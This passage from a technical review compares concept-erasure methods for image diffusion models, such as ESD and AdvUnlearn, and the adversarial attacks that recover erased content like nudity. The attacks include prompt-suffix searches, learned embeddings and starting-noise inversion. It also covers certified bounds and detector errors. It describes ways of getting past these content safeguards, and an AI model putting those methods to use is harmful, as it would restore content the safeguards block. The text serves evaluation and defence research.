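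The ordinary prompts already named the object, and the unerased model produced it from 96.1% of them, compared with 95.0% of the adversarial prompts. More explicit wording is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in ESD's failure rate from 26.5% to 66.7%. Receler's average failure rate barely changed, but its rate for cars rose from 51% to 79%, while its rates for frogs, horses and trucks fell. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without access to the tested model, so a white-box search might have found more failures.

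The finding appears to extend to newer architectures. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) report results on Flux, a generator with a different network design and text encoder. UnlearnDiffAtk raised ESD's failure rate on nudity from 21.1% to 76.1%, but the unerased model's rate also rose, from 44.0% to 100%. Single-attempt Ring-A-Bell mostly failed.

The embedding results support the diagnosis of input filtering. An embedding fitted to the original model probably resembles the concept's name, which the erasure blocks. One fitted to the erased model can bypass the block, and did so more than half the time even against Receler.

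Choosing the starting noise defeated every method, but this is the weakest evidence that a model kept a concept. The testers take a picture of the object and run the generator backwards to find noise that would lead to it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this noise "inherently preserves concept-related information". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it can hold far more detail than a learned embedding.

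Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had used a similar approach in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They reconstructed pictures of erased concepts from models altered by nine methods, including AdvUnlearn, and found that the noise they needed was about as likely to occur as the noise behind ordinary pictures. They concluded that the models had not forgotten the concepts. But they count any ability to generate a picture as memory, including generalising to pictures outside the training data, so a model could count as remembering a picture that came largely from the noise.

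A control experiment in *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this risk is real. An unrestricted search for starting noise could make even a randomly initialised generator, which had learned nothing, reproduce a picture of the target concept. The team then penalised paths from noise to picture that a normal diffusion process would be unlikely to follow. The penalty suppressed the false recoveries from the untrained generator, but the search still recovered erased concepts across twelve erasure methods. Recovery under this penalty is much better evidence of retained knowledge than a reconstructed picture alone.

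## Training erased models to resist, and what passing the test shows

A developer who can search for damaging prompts can also train the model against the ones the search finds. Researchers working on image classifiers call this adversarial training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to concept erasure in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, a NeurIPS paper that introduced AdvUnlearn. Receler had already trained small add-on modules in a similar way, and *R.A.C.E* proposed another adversarial training scheme in May 2024.

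### A search inside the training loop

AdvUnlearn consists of two problems, one inside the other. In the inner problem, a simulated attacker looks for an addition to the concept's name that makes the erased model predict the same noise the original model predicts for the concept. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights so that the addition no longer works. The adjusted model has different weak points, so the attacker searches again. Training repeats this cycle 1,000 times.

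The outer problem is to minimise the sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The first term is ESD's training loss, with the attacker's most recent adversarial prompt, $c_{\text{adv}}$, in place of the concept's name. The second term, $\ell_{\text{keep}}$, is the average squared difference between the noise predictions of the new model, with weights $\theta$, and those of the original. It keeps the new model close to the original on prompts unrelated to the concept. Zhang and colleagues wrote 243 such prompts by putting "a photo of" in front of the names of everyday objects, and had a language model remove any related to the concept. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much the second term counts.

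The developer must also choose which part of the generator to train. ESD alters the noise predictor, but AdvUnlearn works best on the text encoder, which has fewer parameters and processes every typed prompt.

### What resistance costs

The nudity results show why both choices matter. The ASR here comes from UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | none | 100% | 16.70 |
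| ESD | noise predictor | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with plain adversarial training | noise predictor | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | noise predictor | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Plain adversarial training cut ESD's ASR by 30 points but made ordinary pictures clearly worse. Adding the second loss term restored most of the lost quality but raised ASR by 21 points. Only moving the training to the text encoder produced a model that did reasonably well on both ASR and image quality.

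ESD on the text encoder resisted the attack better than anything else in the table, without any adversarial training, because it had wrecked the generator. The paper's main results don't include a version that trains the text encoder with the second loss term but without the inner search, so they don't show how much of AdvUnlearn's resistance comes from adversarial training and how much from the choice to train the text encoder.

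AdvUnlearn still reduces the generator's utility. After it erases nudity, the CLIP score is 0.290, compared with 0.311 for the original generator and 0.302 for ESD. The utility scores may also be slightly too high, because the experiment that introduced the second loss term used prompts from COCO, which also supplies the captions for the utility test. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for damage to concepts closer to the erased one. They asked for pictures in the styles of five other artists after AdvUnlearn had erased Van Gogh, and their classifier failed to recognize the requested style in 27.2% of them, up from 6.2% for the original generator. ESD did worse, at 37.0%.

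Training with AdvUnlearn is also slow. Li, Liu and colleagues needed 53 hours to erase parachutes with it, compared with about three and a half hours with ESD. Zhang and colleagues offer an alternative inner search that cuts the time per cycle by about 85% but raises the ASR on nudity to 28.87%.

The method did better on styles and objects. Its ASR was 2% on Van Gogh's style, compared with ESD's 36%, and 6% on churches, compared with ESD's 60%. FID stayed below 18.1 in both cases. The church test has 50 prompts, so 6% means three attacks succeeded.

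The altered encoder transferred best to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model it came from, where it cut the attack success rate on nudity from 95.74% to 16.20%. It helped much less in two community-made generators, Protogen (83.10% to 42.96%) and DreamShaper (90.14% to 61.27%). Zhang and colleagues call the encoder effective in these two as well. It does lower the attack success rate in both, but DreamShaper still fails on about three in five prompts, so it is not safe against this attack.

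AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder and leaves the noise predictor as it was, so anyone who holds the weights can restore the original generator by putting the standard encoder back. The defence therefore makes most sense for a service that keeps its model on its own servers.

### The same model under other attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tested AdvUnlearn with learned embeddings, the attack of Pham and colleagues:

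| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Two other searches over real words never got above 6%. Zhang and colleagues don't find the higher figures surprising, because a learned embedding can represent an object that was not in the model's training data. That is a fair general caution but a weak defence of this method, whose noise predictor retains everything it learned before erasure.

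In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) bypassed AdvUnlearn's encoder and gave the noise predictor a fitted embedding of a whole prompt. More than 90% of the resulting pictures were in Van Gogh's style. The researchers note that such an embedding is guaranteed to exist. In Lu and colleagues' terms, AdvUnlearn is avoidance by design, because it blocks the route from words to picture but leaves the model able to draw the picture.

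A rival defence deals with learned embeddings much better. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built *STEREO* in two stages. The first uses adversarial training to search thoroughly for a model's weaknesses, and the second erases the concept in one round of fine-tuning, with a substitute concept to limit the damage. Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two defences on nudity in *BARRIER*, which proposes a third method that involves no adversarial training:

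| Method | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% |

AdvUnlearn would rank as the safest model in the table if UnlearnDiffAtk were the only attack used, but it would rank third of four if the only attack were learned embeddings, well behind a method that was not trained against attacks.

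These figures aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. Miksa and colleagues followed STEREO's set-up, in which UnlearnDiffAtk defeats ESD 43% of the time, compared with 73% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and even the unerased generator scores 90% rather than 100%. The learned-embedding results also appear to be percentages of 95 prompts, while AdvUnlearn's own test appears to have used 142. So neither the fall from 21.13% to 3.40% nor the rise from 39.44% to 66.31% shows that AdvUnlearn got better or worse. Results within the table can be compared, and there the same erased model fails on 3% or 66% of prompts depending on the attack.

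*SuMa* (2025), which introduces another erasure method, reports the same pattern. Learned embeddings defeat AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E but not STEREO, which reduces image quality. The size of that reduction seems to depend on the concept. On nudity, Miksa and colleagues found slightly better FID and CLIP scores for STEREO than for AdvUnlearn. For garbage trucks and parachutes, Li, Liu and colleagues found lower CLIP scores for STEREO, and Lu and colleagues found that it had poor accuracy on unrelated concepts.

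AdvUnlearn's results also change under a different search over real words. Beerens and colleagues tested the same models, using the weights that Zhang and colleagues had released, but their search writes a long prompt from scratch instead of adding a few tokens to an existing one. They also used a different classifier. On churches, AdvUnlearn produced the object in 57.0% of images under attack, up from 1.6% without one. On Van Gogh, the figure under attack was 33.0%.

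Their comparison with older attacks deserves less trust. When they ran UnlearnDiffAtk, churches appeared in 4.8% of ESD's images, fewer than the 20.2% they got without any attack. Zhang and colleagues had reached 60%. They had changed how the older attack starts and how much text it can generate, which probably explains most of the gap. This weakens their claim to beat earlier searches by a factor of ten, but it doesn't affect the 57% result, which holds if the classifier labeled those images correctly.

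A method's name can mislead when it covers more than one version. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 64.79% for AdvUnlearn on nudity. Zhang and colleagues reported exactly that figure for the weaker version, which trains the noise predictor, and it is three times the figure for the version they recommend. Li, Li and colleagues present their own method, also called AEGIS, as markedly more robust than earlier ones. But when Li, Liu and colleagues tested it with UnlearnDiffAtk, its ASR averaged 72.50% over six concepts, worse than ESD's 58.11%.

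### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Because a search can miss a prompt that works, the measured ASR can only understate worst-case failure, as long as the detector is accurate.

A defence can lower the ASR by removing damaging prompts or by making them harder for one particular search to find, and a lower ASR doesn't show which happened. This is a concern for AdvUnlearn. Zhang and colleagues treat UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack because its search differs from the one used in training, but both searches look for a short addition to a prompt. An attack that works quite differently would be a better test of whether the damaging prompts are gone.

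The highest rate from any search is therefore also the most informative. Li, Liu and colleagues define resistance as the worst result over all attacks, but rank the methods mainly by the average of five. AdvUnlearn averages 30.05%, with a worst result of 62.08%, and STEREO averages 28.09%, with a worst result of 59.58%. Both worst results come from attacks that start from a picture of the concept or adjust the starting noise, so some of the content may come from the input. A website that accepts only text wouldn't be exposed to these attacks.

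More effort raises the bound as well. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) measured this in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They took a fast version of Stable Diffusion, erased sexual content from it with three methods, and attacked each model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries:

| Method | ASR at 100 queries | ASR at 10,000 queries | Highest of five runs at 10,000 |
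|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | about 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | about 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | about 80% |

An auditor who stopped at 100 queries would have passed all three. None of the curves had levelled off by 10,000 queries, and the spread between runs had grown. Three budgets are too few to predict where the curves would end up, but they show that an ASR means little without the number of queries used to reach it.

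### A certificate in place of a search

Mansi and colleagues propose an upper bound instead. Their method takes the embeddings of 600 prompts about the concept and moves each one by random amounts along a direction that a simple classifier associates with the concept. A second classifier checks whether the moved embedding still encodes the concept. If it does, the erased model generates an image from it, and a third classifier checks the image for the concept.

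Let $p$ be the true probability that the model produces the concept from an embedding drawn in this way. Let $\hat{p}_{\text{text}}$ be the share of moved embeddings in which the second classifier couldn't confirm the concept, and $\hat{p}_{\text{image}}$ the share of generated images in which the third one found it. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\left(p \le \hat{p}_{\text{text}} + \hat{p}_{\text{image}} + \varepsilon\right) \ge 0.99$$

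The first share is included as a precaution, because the method counts every unconfirmed embedding as a possible failure. The margin $\varepsilon$ covers sampling error and the mistakes of the last two classifiers. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, sets the number of trials at about 12,270 images and 138,156 embeddings for each concept.

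For violence on a generator with no erasure, the two shares were 26.8% and 15.8%, and $\varepsilon$ was 31.1%, so the bound is 73.7%. Classifier mistakes alone account for 27 points of it, so such a bound can be quite loose.

According to the abstract, certified bounds exceed attack success rates by 16.2% on average. The paper's figures show that this gap is in percentage points, averaged over all 90 pairings of a bound with an attack. Against the strongest attack in each case, the average gap is about 11 points.

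The published bounds also appear to leave out $\varepsilon$. Some are only about 5%, but the sampling margins add 4 points and typical classifier errors on that generator would add roughly 13 more, so the full guarantees would be much weaker than the published ones. In four of 36 cases, an attack did better than the published bound.

That last result need not be a contradiction, because the certificate gives a probability of failure over one neighbourhood of prompts, not a maximum over all prompts. That probability also depends on how the prompts are sampled and on the classifiers' error staying within the measured limits. A model could have a certified failure rate of 1% and still fail every time on a prompt that an attacker found and posted online. Mansi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks exceeded their bounds using prompts that make little sense as language, but they call such prompts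 unrealistic. These are the prompts that matter in an audit concerned with determined users, who can copy nonsense as easily as English. The study covered six erasure methods, but not AdvUnlearn or STEREO.

### When the detector is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the detector recognises the concept correctly. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that a high ASR "can result from fooling the concept detector" without bringing the concept back. These false positives count as successful attacks, so the measured ASR can exceed the true worst-case rate and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

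Repeated tries make this worse. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, independently of one another. If an attack produces 30 images per prompt and needs only one to be flagged, false alarms alone will make it appear to succeed on 26% of prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues also generate 30 candidates per prompt, so the problem applies to their attack too.

They respond by also using the CLIP score to check whether each image still matches the original prompt. On AdvUnlearn, the images from UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 19.60 on their scale, compared with 27.29 for their own attack. The low score could mean that the detector was fooled, or that the attack produced the concept but lost the rest of the scene. A CLIP score can't distinguish between the two, and a nude figure in the wrong setting still means the erasure failed.

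The detection rules can matter as much as any error. Li, Liu and colleagues count a picture as nudity if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits. They count a painting as a Van Gogh if the name is among the classifier's top ten predictions. Under these rules and with a different set of prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AdvUnlearn averaged 25.65% over the six concepts, compared with about 9% in Zhang and colleagues' own results.

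### Resistance to further training

Li, Liu and colleagues also tried to train Van Gogh's style back into erased models, using 2,000 imitations and 100 short training steps. The style was still absent from 72.5% of AdvUnlearn's pictures afterwards, compared with at most 18.5% for the other five methods they tested. However, they trained only additions to the noise predictor and left AdvUnlearn's altered encoder in place, although swapping the encoder would have been quicker.

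Sijia Liu's group has applied a similar test to language models, in a paper Yimeng Zhang did not co-write. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), by Chongyu Fan, Jinghan Jia, Yihua Zhang, Anil Ramakrishna, Mingyi Hong and Liu, also judges unlearning by what an adversary can recover, but the adversary retrains the model instead of rewording a prompt. Miksa and colleagues class the paper among defences that flatten the loss landscape, so that small changes to the weights have less effect.
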